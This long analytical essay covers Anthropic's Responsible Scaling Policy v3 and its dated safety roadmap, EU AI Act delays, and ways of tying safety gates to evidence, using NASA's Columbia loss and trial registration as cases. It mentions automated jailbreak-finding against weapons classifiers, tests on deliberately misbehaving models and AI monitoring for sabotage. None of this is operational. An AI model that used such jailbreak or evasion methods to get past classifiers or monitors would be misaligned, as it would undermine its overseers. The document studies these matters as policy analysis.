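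Anthropic still promises to delay "highly capable" models, broadly those that could double the pace of AI progress, in two situations. If it is clearly ahead of every competitor, it will wait until it has a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it loses its lead. If all its competitors with such models have strong safety measures, it will wait until its own measures match theirs. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, published in the newsletter thezvi, points out that neither promise covers what it considers the most likely case, a close competitor with weaker safeguards. In April 2026 Anthropic clarified that it remained free to pause in other circumstances, but this does not oblige it to. It has revised its definition of a highly capable model twice since February, and admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

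### The Frontier Safety Roadmap

Version 3.0 added two kinds of public document. Risk Reports assess the dangers of Anthropic's models every three to six months, and the Frontier Safety Roadmap lists safety goals with target dates. Anthropic describes these as public goals "against which we will openly grade our progress", not "hard commitments". Missing a date does not stop a launch. The old policy could block a launch until its conditions were met, but it set no dates for meeting them.

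The first roadmap had eight goals, and Anthropic had closed five of them by 19 October 2026. The quotations below come from *Previous goals* (Anthropic, 2026), an archive of earlier wording, and from the update log on the current roadmap (Anthropic, 2026). The security goal has three rows because it led to two more specific goals.

| Goal | Original wording | Target date | Later changes | Closing statement |
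|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start security projects | "selected and begun 1-3 project(s)" | 1 April 2026 | None | 2 April: complete, with two projects under way |
| Extreme-security prototype, Phase 1 | "an inventory of needed components and preliminary analysis of costs and timelines" | 15 May 2026 | On 5 May, moved to 30 September | 19 October: "broadly achieved the substantive components" |
| Provable inference | A prototype for "reliably, provably" signing model outputs | 30 September 2026 | In October, renamed "inference verification" | 19 October: "broadly achieved the second goal in full" |
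| Data retention | "a comprehensive internal report" | 1 April 2026 | None | Report finished 29 March; on 5 May, no further dated goal |
| Policy roadmap | "a set of ambitious policy proposals" | 1 July 2026 | None | 8 July: the company's Advanced AI Framework fulfils the goal |
| Upholding Claude's Constitution | Includes "thoroughly red-team our alignment arguments" | 1 October 2026 | On 10 July, publication rule reworded | 19 October: retired, with red-teaming "not as extensively as we had intended" |
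| Internal red-teaming | Findings "more substantial in aggregate than our bug bounty findings" | 1 January 2027 | None | 19 October: completed on 6 October, by "the test we set" |

Anthropic judged all of these results itself and cites no outside assessment in its log. The goals differ in how precisely Anthropic defined success beforehand and in how much an outsider can check.

### The security projects

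To meet its initial security goal, Anthropic only had to choose one to three projects and begin them. It chose two. One was a very small prototype of its main workflows under extreme security, with isolated networks and matching physical protections, to find out how much these would slow the company down. The other was a way to sign a model's outputs so that Anthropic could verify which weights had produced them, which would help it detect an attacker who had secretly altered a model.

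Phase 1 of the prototype was due on 15 May. Ten days before, Anthropic postponed the deadline by four and a half months, saying that it wanted to concentrate on broader security improvements, which it expected to reduce risk more. It had also come to doubt that isolated networks were feasible within a year or two. These reasons are plausible, and changing priorities is different from weakening a goal simply because the company cannot carry it out, which the roadmap says it will "strive to avoid". But an outsider cannot tell from a later date whether a team has fallen behind or moved to more useful work. The new date was still within a limit that Anthropic had set in February, when it gave each project six months to answer its main questions.

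In October Anthropic said that it had built prototype environments and an inventory of the controls it needed, and had begun putting those controls into use. It had not focused on the physical protections, which were part of the description of the whole project. On a strict reading, Phase 1 required only the inventory and an analysis of costs and timelines, so it required neither the physical protections nor a working prototype.

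The analysis of costs and timelines is less clear. Anthropic said it had tested the effect on productivity and explored which systems would take longest to change, but it gave no figures, so outsiders still do not know how much extreme security would slow down an AI company. On the day it closed the goal, Anthropic added the physical security of datacentres, a related but separate task, to a goal due in July 2027.

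Anthropic has a stronger case for calling the signing prototype a success. The prototype runs on the systems that serve Anthropic's models and checks that outputs come from a particular set of weights. While developing it, Anthropic began signing all internal traffic between its models and other systems, which caught one rare but harmless fault. Anthropic renamed the project from "provable inference" to "inference verification", explaining that it could achieve high assurance in several ways and that the old name was too narrow. If the prototype offers something weaker than proof, Anthropic lowered the standard as it closed the goal. An independent engineer could test the prototype by altering a model's weights and checking whether it detects the change.

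### Data retention and the policy roadmap

Many of Anthropic's customers have "zero data retention" agreements, which protect sensitive information but make misuse harder to detect. One of Anthropic's goals was to write an internal report on how different data-retention policies could improve safeguards. Anthropic finished the report three days early. The criterion was clear, but it required only that the report exist, and outsiders cannot read it.

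The goal was less clear about what would follow the report. Its summary said that Anthropic would "set new Frontier Safety Roadmap goals based on it", but the details also allowed the company to announce within six weeks that it would not, which it did on 5 May, within the time allowed. Anthropic explained that it had begun a major project to improve data retention for some future models and that other internal processes would keep the project moving. That may well be true, but Anthropic met its target with a report about better safeguards, and the public has no date by which to expect the safeguards themselves to improve.

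The policy goal was due on 1 July, and Anthropic declared it fulfilled a week later. The log does not include the publication date of the Advanced AI Framework, so perhaps only the announcement was late. Outsiders can judge this goal more easily than most, because Anthropic wrote the proposals to persuade policymakers, but people disagree about what counts as "ambitious". The goal described a "regulatory ladder", with stricter requirements for more dangerous models, but did not specify how strict any step had to be. Anthropic said in July that it would set a new policy goal, and published two in October.

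### The retired alignment goal

Claude's Constitution sets out how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave. The related goal had four main parts. Anthropic would keep the public version up to date, check a sample of its training data against the document, and assess whether its models behaved accordingly, partly by studying their internal workings. It would also red-team its arguments that the models were safe, which meant looking for ways those arguments could fail. This would probably include checking whether its methods could expose models it had deliberately trained to misbehave. When it set the goal, Anthropic acknowledged that its red-teaming so far had not been thorough.

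In July, Anthropic reworded its rule on publishing changes to the Constitution. The original rule gave the company 90 days from an internal update to publish the new text. Now the 90 days begin when it deploys a model trained on that text, whether internally or to the public. If Anthropic had revised the Constitution on 1 March and first deployed a model trained on the new version on 1 September, the change would have moved the deadline from 30 May to 30 November. Anthropic called this a clarification. The new rule gives the company more time, but it is arguably more sensible, because a draft that is never used to train a deployed model matters little to the public.

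On 19 October, 18 days after the target date, Anthropic retired the goal. It reported that it had kept the Constitution up to date and measured every assessed model against it, and that studies of models' internal workings had become an important part of its assessments. It had red-teamed its safety arguments less than it intended. It had also stopped routine checks of training data because they found nothing its existing reviews had missed, and a later check of another sample found nothing either.

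That is a reasonable ground for dropping a redundant check. But, as with the Pentagon's document reviews, finding little does not prove a check useless. This one may have been too weak to detect a problem. Anthropic could test this by adding examples that violate the Constitution to a sample and counting how many the check detects. Its closing statement does not mention such a test.

Anthropic voluntarily disclosed the red-teaming shortfall, which outsiders would have had trouble discovering. But the goal had no measure of "thoroughly", so nobody can tell how far the company fell short. The word "retired" also leaves unclear whether Anthropic considers the goal missed. Its policy requires Risk Reports to discuss any goals it failed to meet, which could settle the question. Since October the roadmap has had no dated alignment goal. Anthropic kept the 90-day publication rule and said it would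 think further about which goals work best.

### Twenty-four comparisons

The red-teaming goal had the most specific test. Anthropic screens conversations with classifiers, which are separate AI systems that block requests about biological and other weapons. It pays outsiders a bounty for finding jailbreaks that get past these classifiers. Its goal was to develop an internal method at least as good at finding jailbreaks as all the bounty participants combined. In February it had only "moderate confidence" that it would succeed by 1 January 2027.

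Anthropic completed the goal on 6 October, 87 days early, and announced this on 19 October. Its automated system attempted the same eight questions as the bounty hunters against three generations of classifiers, for a total of 24 comparisons. The system beat the best human submission in 23 and equalled it in the other. It took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties had taken weeks to months.

This is impressive, and the best human entry is a stricter comparison than a typical one. But the 24 results are not independent, because they use the same eight questions and successive classifiers probably share some weaknesses. If they were independent, 24 successes out of 24 would suggest, at 95% confidence, that the system would match or beat the best human in at least 88% of similar comparisons. If only the eight questions counted as independent, the figure would be about 69%.

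Anthropic fixed the general test in February, but not the number of questions or how to score them. The phrase "more substantial in aggregate" also left room for judgement. For example, hundreds of people might find a wider variety of jailbreaks than one system does, even if the system wins on every question. The original goal also covered chemical weapons, but Anthropic's reported comparison used only biological-weapons classifiers. Anthropic plans to publish a more detailed account. Outsiders could check the result much better if Anthropic included the scoring rules and let an independent group grade the submissions without knowing which came from humans.

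The goal measured how well Anthropic finds weaknesses, and success did not require it to fix them.

### The goals still open

Three of the original goals remain. Anthropic aims to have a system by 1 January 2027 that investigates attacks with little or no human help, beginning with possible cyberattacks on some of its products. By the same date, it wants central records of all its critical AI development work, with AI systems searching them for signs of theft, sabotage or other worrying behaviour. The broad security goal is to complete "a strong majority" of a list of improvements by 1 July 2027. That wording fits poorly with Anthropic's own observation that security depends on its weakest link, because a company can complete most of the list without fixing its weakest point.

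The two new policy goals are a proposal on how governments can support independent evaluators inside AI companies, due on 15 December 2026, and a framework for controlling the pace of AI development, due on 15 January 2027. For the second, Anthropic promises to publish either a proposal or an explanation of why it decided against one, and either document would satisfy the goal.

A company should be free to conclude that an idea is bad, and publishing its reasons is better than forcing out a weak proposal to meet a date. But once the goal is closed, readers will need to know whether Anthropic published a proposal or its reasons for not making one, since "completed" would describe either. The data-retention goal had a similar alternative, and Anthropic chose not to set a new goal.

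The dates matter because Anthropic thinks AI systems could plausibly automate the work of large research teams as early as the beginning of 2027. It expects to have met most of its roadmap goals by then, but it has not promised to wait for them if the capability arrives first.

### The company's case for dated goals

Anthropic's main argument for the roadmap is that dates make an organisation do work it would otherwise put off. Many of the goals need help from departments with different managers and priorities, and some conflict with commercial aims. Publishing a goal lets all of them know what the company has decided to do. Anthropic cites its ASL-3 safeguards as evidence. It says that it developed increasingly accurate classifiers because it had to comply with its own policy, and that the safeguards proved feasible at a reasonable cost.

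The ASL-3 example is stronger evidence for forcing functions in general than for the roadmap. Under the old policy, Anthropic treated the ASL-3 safeguards as a requirement for launching more capable models, so a team that finished late could delay a product, whereas missing a roadmap goal doesn't delay one. The public promise may have been the main source of pressure in both cases, but the ASL-3 example doesn't show how much of the effect came from the promise and how much from the threatened delay.

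Anthropic finished the roadmap's automated red-teaming system early, although it was only moderately confident in February, and completed the data-retention report on time. It postponed one security task and fell short on red-teaming its alignment arguments. This record provides some evidence about the effect of public dates, but nobody knows how quickly Anthropic would have done the work without them. Anthropic also chose goals it considered achievable, so a good record would be likely even if the dates had no effect.

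Anthropic is more open about changes than many developers. Its log records even the correction of a wrong date, and the archive lets readers compare the old and new wording. Stelling and colleagues had criticised companies for weakening their frameworks without clear justification, and the log addresses much of that complaint for the roadmap. This openness also lets people criticise the company in detail. Without the archive, few people would have noticed that the closing statement for the security prototype left out part of the original plan.

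An Anthropic spokesperson defended version 3.0 in a statement to CNN, carried by the television station KQ2, as the company's strongest policy yet on "public accountability and transparency". The regular reports and dated goals support this claim because they make Anthropic more open about its decisions, but version 3.0 also removed the rules that limited those decisions.

### The critics' case

Most criticism concerns that loss of limits. Engadget's *Anthropic weakens its safety pledge* described the change as replacing tripwires with disclosure, and noted that it came in the same month as a $30 billion investment in the company, though the timing does not show that the investment caused it. Chris Painter, METR's policy director, had reviewed an early draft. According to Slashdot's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge* (2026), he told TIME that the company saw a need for "triage mode"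 in its safety planning, since AI capabilities were advancing faster than the methods for assessing and reducing risk.

thezvi goes further and argues that nothing in version 3.0 binds the company, which can change any part of it. The policy asks for "strong arguments" that models are safe, but Anthropic decides whether its own arguments are strong. thezvi considers the lack of a gate before deployment the most important omission, and worries that Anthropic will lose the practical ability to pause if it never has to prepare for one. The newsletter nevertheless expects the policy and the roadmap to have some influence on what the company does.

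Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, must approve each Risk Report and decide whether development and deployment can go ahead. If the case for going ahead depends heavily on competitors posing similar risks, the board and a separate oversight body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, must also approve the report. The approvers can refuse, but no written condition requires them to, except in the limited cases involving competitors.

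The outside checks are narrow too. The policy requires an external review of a Risk Report only if the report covers a highly capable model and omits information important to judging the risk. Since April 2026, the Trust has also been able to request one. About once a year, another organisation checks whether Anthropic has followed its procedures, but this review does not examine "substantive outcomes". The reviewer could confirm that Anthropic published and updated a roadmap, but would not have to test whether the signing prototype works.

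Williams and Freund think Anthropic is still mostly "grading its own homework". They suggest that it could commit to minimum staffing or spending for its roadmap goals, and require the board's approval before deploying models above a certain capability. They first reacted negatively to version 3.0, but viewed it more favourably after studying it closely. They concluded that admitting the limits of a promise was better than retaining one the company would not follow, and that a roadmap of concrete goals made the company's progress easier to assess.

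That is a fair defence of replacing the pause commitment, and it doesn't require Anthropic to be the final judge of whether it met its goals. The company has committed to hosting independent evaluators with unusually deep access to its models and internal information. It could ask them to examine each goal before closing it and to publish their verdict beside its own.

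## The EU AI Act: obligations due before their standards existed

Anthropic could postpone its own safety goals with an entry in a log, but postponing the obligations in the European Union's AI Act required a new law. The European Commission proposed it, and the European Parliament and the Council (the member states' governments) had to agree to it. It took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the main obligations for high-risk AI systems were due to apply. The companies concerned still did not have the technical standards meant to show them how to comply.

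### How the Act was meant to work

The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. Its high-risk category covers stand-alone systems for sensitive uses, such as recruitment, credit scoring, education and law enforcement. It also covers AI in regulated products such as medical devices, toys and lifts. Under the original timetable, the obligations for high-risk systems would apply to stand-alone systems from 2 August 2026 and to AI in products a year later.

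Providers of these systems must manage risks, check their data, keep records, make human oversight possible and reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy and security. The Act leaves the technical detail to harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the European Commission's request. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission reviews whether a published standard accurately reflects the law and, if it does, publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. Authorities then presume that a company following the standard meets the legal requirements the standard covers, which is known as a presumption of conformity.

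Companies can comply without using the standards, but then they have to show for themselves that, for example, their system's accuracy is appropriate. In effect, the standards supply the criteria for judging compliance. The Act set the deadline separately, so the obligations would apply on time even if those criteria were missing.

### Late standards

In 2023 the Commission asked the European Committee for Standardization (CEN) and its electrotechnical counterpart, CENELEC, to write the standards. According to Euronews (2025), the standards were due by August 2025, which would have given companies about a year to apply them. By April 2025 the two bodies were saying they would finish in 2026.

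The newsletter adamleonsmith attributes the delay to the complexity of the work, an already tight schedule and the standards bodies' limited resources. Some of the Act's requirements also had no equivalent in existing international standards, and the responsible committee, one of the largest and most diverse in European standardisation, had to reach a consensus.

In October 2025 the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC (2025) agreed on exceptional measures to finish the standards by the last quarter of 2026. A small group of experts would complete six of the most delayed drafts before the committee's working groups gave final comments. National members and other interested parties could still respond to each draft in a public enquiry. If the result was positive, the boards would skip the usual formal vote and leave any comments from the enquiry for the next version of the standard.

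This could save months, and a company may prefer an imperfect standard to none. But the standards bodies could also publish a text on time despite a known fault and correct it later. Some comments will be trivial, but others may concern a test that doesn't work. According to the law firm CMS, several committee members warned that the measures could undermine consensus and have serious unintended consequences. CEN and CENELEC replied that the process remained open and that the measures were temporary. The EU's ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, has since asked the Commission to make the drafting more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

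EN 18286, on quality management, was the first standard to complete the whole procedure. The law firm Arthur Cox reported the Commission's reference to it in the firm's *Horizon Scanner* (2026), dated 2 December, four weeks before the end of CEN and CENELEC's target period for finishing the standards. A company that follows the standard is presumed to conform with the Act's article on quality management systems, which concerns how a company organises its work, but its product is not presumed to be accurate enough.

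Like the standards bodies, member states ran late in setting up the authorities that would enforce the rules. The Commission also missed its own deadline for guidance on which systems are high-risk, as IAPP's *European Commission misses deadline for AI Act guidance on high-risk systems* reported. The industry group Chamber of Progress said that companies deserved "the same breathing room" that policymakers had given themselves.

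### The Commission's trigger

On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI. Under the proposal, the high-risk rules would apply only after the Commission had adopted a decision confirming that "adequate measures in support of compliance" were available. Stand-alone systems would then have six months to comply and products 12 months. Even without a timely decision, the rules would apply from 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 for products.

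The condition was less strict than it looked, because the proposal did not define "adequate" and the support could include common specifications and the Commission's own guidelines as well as harmonised standards. The Commission could therefore have started the countdown to the obligations once its guidelines were written, or waited for every standard, and it would have been judging the readiness of its own work, among other things.

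The Council adopted its position on 13 March 2026, and Parliament voted on 26 March. Both wanted fixed dates, which changed little of the timetable. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) deleted the decision and the six- and 12-month periods but kept the two long-stop dates, which became the dates of application. They are now law in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026).

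Parliament's committees wanted predictability and legal certainty, according to SCL's *Council of the EU agrees position to streamline rules on AI*. The law firm Stevens & Bolton says the Council's position was meant to give companies certainty and time to prepare. Parliament also wanted to avoid further delays, and added that the Commission should have the supporting measures in place "in due time". That sentence remains in the final law's preamble, but it carries no penalty if the Commission is late again.

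### A hiring company under each rule

Suppose a company sells software that reads CVs and ranks job applicants. The Legal 500's *AI In HR* (2026) lists both as typical high-risk uses. CEN and CENELEC finish the standards either at the end of 2026, as planned, or a year late. Suppose also, for simplicity, that the Commission approves the standards and confirms that support is available on the day they are finished, though in practice its review would take longer. The last row shows a rule with no long-stop date, for comparison.

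| Rule | If the standards are ready on 31 December 2026 | If they are ready on 31 December 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Original Act | Obligations start 2 August 2026, five months before the standards | Obligations start 2 August 2026, 17 months before the standards |
| Commission's proposal | 30 June 2027, six months after | 2 December 2027, 29 days before |
| Law as adopted | 2 December 2027, 11 months after | 2 December 2027, 29 days before |
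| Condition with no long-stop date | 30 June 2027, six months after | 30 June 2028, six months after |

The adopted law's fixed date can never make the obligations start earlier than they would have under the Commission's proposal. If the standards are a year late, the obligations start on the same date under both. For a stand-alone system, the dates differ only if the Commission would have made its decision before 2 June 2027, six months before the long-stop date. The fixed date then gives the company longer to prepare and leaves job applicants without the Act's protections for longer.

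With standards a year late, the company would have to use its own methods to comply for 29 days, and might have to redo some of the work when the standards appeared. It would also assess its own compliance, because biometric systems are the only stand-alone systems that can currently require an assessment by an outside body.

The company could also avoid most of this by launching early. The rules cover a system already on the market only if its design changes significantly after the date of application. According to the preamble, one unit on the market is enough to qualify the whole type and model for this exemption. If the company sold its first copy on 1 December 2027, it could keep selling identical copies without meeting the high-risk requirements. Providers and users of systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. Companies update most software often,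 so the exemption may not last long. But it gives them a reason to launch before the date, perhaps with less testing, and to describe later changes as minor.

A practical reason for such an exemption is that companies cannot easily redesign every product already in use by a single date. The Commission's trigger would not have removed the incentive either, because companies would have had at least six months' notice.

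### Arguments for a condition and for a date

The case for making the obligations depend on standards is simplest for small companies. Niestadt (2026) summarises the lobbying in *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a briefing for members of the European Parliament. SME United, which represents small businesses, wanted the obligations linked to standards and official guidance because its members needed both before the rules applied. Two telecommunications groups, Connect Europe and GSMA, asked for a full year after the standards were in place. In the example above, that would delay the hiring company's obligations until the end of 2028.

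If a law takes effect only when a condition is met, whoever controls the condition can delay the law. Here the Commission and the standards committee would have shared that control, and the committee's members include companies that the law will regulate. A company that benefited from delay could prolong the drafting by raising objections, and outsiders would struggle to tell these from honest technical doubts. An open-ended condition has this weakness even if no company has exploited it. The Commission's long-stop dates limited the problem, so it counts much more against the telecommunications groups' version than against the proposal that Parliament rejected.

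The better argument against the Commission's proposal is that a company selling a stand-alone system might have learned only six months ahead when its obligations would begin. That is little time to retrain a model, test it and write the documentation, so a careful company would have had to prepare for an early start that might not come. CCIA Europe, an association of technology and communications companies, asked for fixed deadlines on the same dates that Parliament and the Council chose. Both dates were already in the Commission's text, so the match doesn't show that its lobbying decided the matter.

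A fixed date provides certainty only if companies believe it. The original date of 2 August 2026 was also fixed, and legislators moved it less than a week before it arrived. Companies that had spent money to be ready on time gained little from it, while those that had waited got another 16 months. The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) sensibly advises companies not to count on a further extension, but some will remember that companies benefited from waiting last time.

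The first date also did not get the standards finished. It may have contributed to the faster procedure of October 2025, but the drafts were already late by then. The new dates allow more time. If CEN and CENELEC finish at the end of 2026, 11 months will remain for the Commission to review the standards and for companies to apply them. The Commission has until 2 September 2027, only three months before the first obligations apply, to publish guidance on how providers should monitor high-risk systems after sale. Parliament had asked for this guidance by 2 February.

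Bargaining can also produce a date that looks like an estimate of how long the work will take. The Omnibus gave companies with generative AI systems already on the market extra time to start marking AI-generated content. The Commission proposed six months, Parliament wanted three and CCIA Europe wanted 12, and the final law allows four.

BEUC, the European consumer organisation, was concerned about the delay, and non-governmental organisations responding to the Commission's consultation disputed that the timetable needed to change. The Commission estimated that the new timetable would save businesses between €68 million and €204 million. It carried out no separate impact assessment because it considered the amendments technical. The savings estimate leaves out any harm to people whom a faulty system rejects for a job or a loan during the delay, so it is not enough to judge whether the delay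 was worthwhile.

### The code of practice for general-purpose models

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Developers of these models can sign a code of practice, which independent experts drafted in consultation with companies, academics and civil society. The code was due by 2 May 2025, three months before the developers' obligations began on 2 August. The Commission published it on 10 July, 23 days before the obligations began.

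The drafters reduced the number of commitments in the safety chapter, which applies to the most powerful models, from 16 in the third draft of March 2025 to ten in the final version. They merged some commitments, so the smaller number does not necessarily mean weaker rules, and the final code still requires developers to assess severe risks, protect their models from theft and report serious incidents. They published no draft between March and July, so outsiders cannot tell which changes they made after the May deadline or whether the extra ten weeks improved the code.

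Critics attacked the code from both sides. Meta refused to sign, arguing that it created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. Dozens of European companies called that month for a two-year pause in the Act's main obligations. Some civil society groups complained that industry had influenced the drafting too much and weakened the result.

The EU did not postpone these obligations when the code was late. Keeping the date was easier than it was for high-risk systems, because the rules affected far fewer companies, many with large legal and technical staffs. The Commission also could not fine these companies until 2 August 2026, more than a year after the code was finished. The code gives them less legal protection than a harmonised standard would, since following it does not create a presumption of conformity.

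## Ways to tie a gate to evidence

The EU's legislators had to choose between a date and a condition for their high-risk rules, but a company planning its own work can use both. The date sets when work should be finished and reported, while the gate opens only on evidence. Six practices help keep the date and the gate separate: fixing the test and the judge in advance, choosing a judge who isn't responsible for the schedule, stating dates as probabilities, deciding beforehand what happens if the date arrives before the evidence, publishing every change to the goal, and letting outsiders audit the result. People have tried all six, mostly outside AI, and have found ways around each.

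### Fixing the test and the judge in advance

A team that follows the first rule writes down the exit criterion, the test and the judge's name before anyone sees a result, so that nobody can choose them after learning which choice would let the team pass. Event-driven engineering reviews work this way.

Medical research provides some of the best evidence for choosing the measure of success before a test begins. Around 2000, researchers running large American trials began to register their main outcome publicly before they started. In a 2015 paper, Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin compared 55 large trials of heart-disease treatments that had the same government funder. Of the 30 published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit, against two of the 25 published later (8%). Researchers who had not registered a main outcome could measure several and report the best one. If researchers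 test a useless treatment on ten independent outcomes, the chance that at least one looks significant at the usual 5% level is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Registration may not explain the whole change, because standard care had also improved and left less room for new treatments to help.

The rule fails if people can rewrite the criterion when time runs short. The physicist Richard Feynman, who helped investigate the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986, warned that engineering often cannot keep up with a launch schedule, and that "the criteria are altered so that flights may still be certified in time". The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) quotes him because the board found the same habit at NASA 17 years later.

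A condition can also be too vague to check. In August 2026 OpenAI kept its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on hold until it could "establish more evidence of alignment", according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). OpenAI's statement did not specify how much evidence would be enough, so outsiders could not judge whether the company had met its condition when it restarted the run later that month.

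### A judge who does not own the schedule

The shuttle Columbia broke up on 1 February 2003 as it returned to Earth, killing all seven astronauts. Insulating foam from the external fuel tank had struck its wing during the launch 16 days earlier. Investigators attributed the decision to keep flying shuttles despite this problem partly to the launch date of a different mission, more than a year away.

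In 2001 the International Space Station was late and over budget, and NASA needed to convince the White House and Congress that it could keep to a plan. It set 19 February 2004 as the launch date for Node 2, the module that would complete the American core of the station. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board later accepted that the date was realistic when NASA first approved it, and managers assumed that they could delay it if necessary. But by late summer 2002, problems had used up the spare time in the schedule, and meeting the date would take ten flights in less than 16 months.

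The managers of the shuttle and station programmes briefed NASA's head every month, and typically more than half of their slides covered the days of margin left before the Node 2 date. Headquarters sent managers a screensaver that counted down to that date. To make up time, the station programme reduced some testing, did more tasks in parallel and planned a third shift.

On 7 October 2002, a piece of foam came off the tank of another shuttle, Atlantis, and hit one of its boosters. NASA had a gate for such events. If it classified a problem as an "in-flight anomaly", a named organisation had to resolve it before the next launch, or prove that it did not threaten the vehicle or crew. NASA's photo analysts recommended this classification, which the agency had used for every earlier foam loss it knew of from that part of the tank. But a panel chaired by the shuttle programme's manager instead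 assigned an "action" to find the cause.

NASA could launch with an action still open. The report on the cause was due on 5 December, after the next shuttle's planned launch on 10 November. The due date then slipped until after Columbia's flight, so NASA flew two missions with the cause still unresolved. The investigators thought the Node 2 date appeared to have influenced the decision, because delaying the November flight past early December would have made that date impossible to meet. The delay would also have kept the station's crew in orbit beyond their 180-day limit.

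The safety office at NASA headquarters did not stop this. At the readiness review on 31 October, it put the probability that no foam would come off the same part of the tank at 99%. The investigators called the calculation "sleight-of-hand" because it left out three known losses and all the flights without usable pictures. They counted seven losses in 72 flights with good pictures, or about 10%. Over the ten flights planned before the deadline, the chance of losing foam there at least once would be about 10% at a loss rate of 1% per flight, and 65% at a rate of 10%.

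Senior NASA managers denied undue pressure to meet the date, but the workforce disagreed, and the investigators found that the evidence supported the workforce's view. Another cause was that NASA had tolerated foam strikes since the first shuttle flight in 1981. It had also launched with open foam anomalies before, including on a series of nine flights that it used to try out repairs.

The investigators recommended an independent technical authority, funded directly by headquarters and with no responsibility for schedule or cost. It would control the technical requirements, grant any waivers, decide what counted as an anomaly and verify that each shuttle was ready to launch. The shuttle programme had held most of these powers while also being responsible for meeting launch dates.

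NASA created such an authority under its chief engineer, but soon replaced it with a version that works through the engineering staff at its field centres. An engineer who disagrees with a programme can still appeal through a separate chain of command, which ends with NASA's administrator. In June 2006 the chief engineer and the head of safety both recommended against launching the shuttle Discovery because of the foam remaining on its tank. The administrator, Michael Griffin, overruled them, arguing that the crew could shelter on the station if foam damaged the shuttle. Discovery flew safely in July.

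The new system brought the objections into the open, which the October 2002 review had not done. But someone responsible for the schedule still made the final decision, and one safe flight does not show that he was right. A judge needs expertise and time as well as independence, as QinetiQ's unread reports on the Nimrod showed.

### Dates stated as probabilities

Since 2009 NASA has required most projects costing more than $250 million to calculate a joint confidence level, the probability of finishing both on time and within budget, before construction begins. NASA normally sets the budget and completion date so that this probability is 70%.

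Planners start with a schedule that links every major task to the tasks that depend on it. They attach a cost to each task, including costs that grow the longer the task takes, such as salaries. They replace single estimates with ranges and add specific risks, such as a one-in-five chance that an instrument fails its vibration test and needs three more months. A computer then simulates the project thousands of times, drawing different values each time. The joint confidence level for a given date and budget is the share of simulations that finish by that date and within that budget.

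Suppose that a simulated project finishes on time in 8,000 of 10,000 runs, stays within budget in 7,800 and does both in 7,000. The joint confidence level is 70%, lower than the 80% for schedule alone or the 78% for budget alone. Because the simulation models the links between tasks, it also accounts for much of the dependence that makes a list of separate 80% estimates hard to interpret.

Projects have had mixed results under the policy. OSIRIS-REx, which collected samples from an asteroid, launched on schedule in 2016 and under budget. Europa Clipper, a mission to one of Jupiter's moons, launched in October 2024, 11 months before its committed date, but exceeded its original budget of $4.25 billion. In 2014 NASA committed, at 70% confidence, to having its Space Launch System rocket ready by November 2018, but the rocket first flew in November 2022.

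One late project does not show that the forecast was wrong, because about three in ten should miss a 70% target. With a sound method, usually 10 to 18 out of 20 independent projects would meet their targets, so it takes many projects to detect even a fairly large bias. But a four-year overrun suggests that the simulation left out something important. Planners can only include the risks they think of, and they may choose narrow ranges if wide ones would make the project look too expensive to approve.

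An AI company could publish its dates in the same form, such as a 50% chance of meeting a security goal by June and an 80% chance by October. This would reduce false precision and, over several years, show how well the company forecasts. The forecasts should not affect whether the gate opens, because the chance of finishing by a date does not measure how safe the work will be on that date.

### If the date comes before the evidence

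Somebody has to decide what happens if a deadline arrives before its condition is met, and that decision is easier to make honestly a year earlier. There are three common defaults.

The first is a hold, which stops the work until the condition is met. OpenAI's monitoring rules of August 2026 include a small one. If staff receive an alert that a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, they have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, Help Net Security reports, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. Missing this deadline is meant to stop the work, whereas the shuttle programme's report on foam could run late without affecting the next launch.

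A hold's main weakness is that stopping is costly, which gives people a reason to end the hold early or reclassify the problem. Singh reports in *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* that OpenAI ended its September training pause on 1 October, after adding safeguards. Three weeks later METR and Redwood Research, two groups that evaluate AI safety, said they had found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system. This suggests that the outside testing should have come before the restart, though it does not prove that OpenAI resumed too soon, since no hold can last until every fault is known.

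The second default is a long-stop date, like the one in the European Commission's rejected trigger. It suits a legal duty but would be dangerous at a launch gate, because a company could release an untested model if the tests took too long. Long-stop dates should therefore only bring protections into force.

Under the third default, permission lapses unless somebody renews it. A company might let its staff use a new model for six months, after which they would lose access unless the model passed another review. Nobody would then have to prove that the model is dangerous to stop its use. But renewals easily become routine, especially when a lapse would be disruptive. Congress authorises the FDA's user fees for five years at a time, so it has to re-examine the programme regularly. It has renewed the fees every time since 1992. If they had lapsed, the agency would have lost many of its reviewers.

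### A public log of changes

Goals sometimes have to change, and a public log lets outsiders judge whether they changed for good reasons. Anthropic's log already lets them judge several changes. Medical researchers have kept such records for much longer, in trial registers that show what they said they would measure and when they said it.

Ben Goldacre and colleagues at the University of Oxford used these records to check 67 trials published in five leading medical journals in 2015 and 2016. In 58 of them, the researchers had left out outcomes they had promised to report or added new ones without explanation. Goldacre's team sent a correction letter for each of the 58, and the journals published only 23. The public records made the changes easy to prove, but they did not stop researchers from making them.

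A log therefore needs readers who can act on what they find. Each entry should record the old wording, the new wording, the reason for the change, who approved it, and whether the existing work would have met the old version. The last item would have answered the main question about Anthropic's narrower security standard of May 2025. People can also change how they interpret a sentence without changing its wording, so the log should include the judge's decisions too.

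### Outside audits in New York and Illinois

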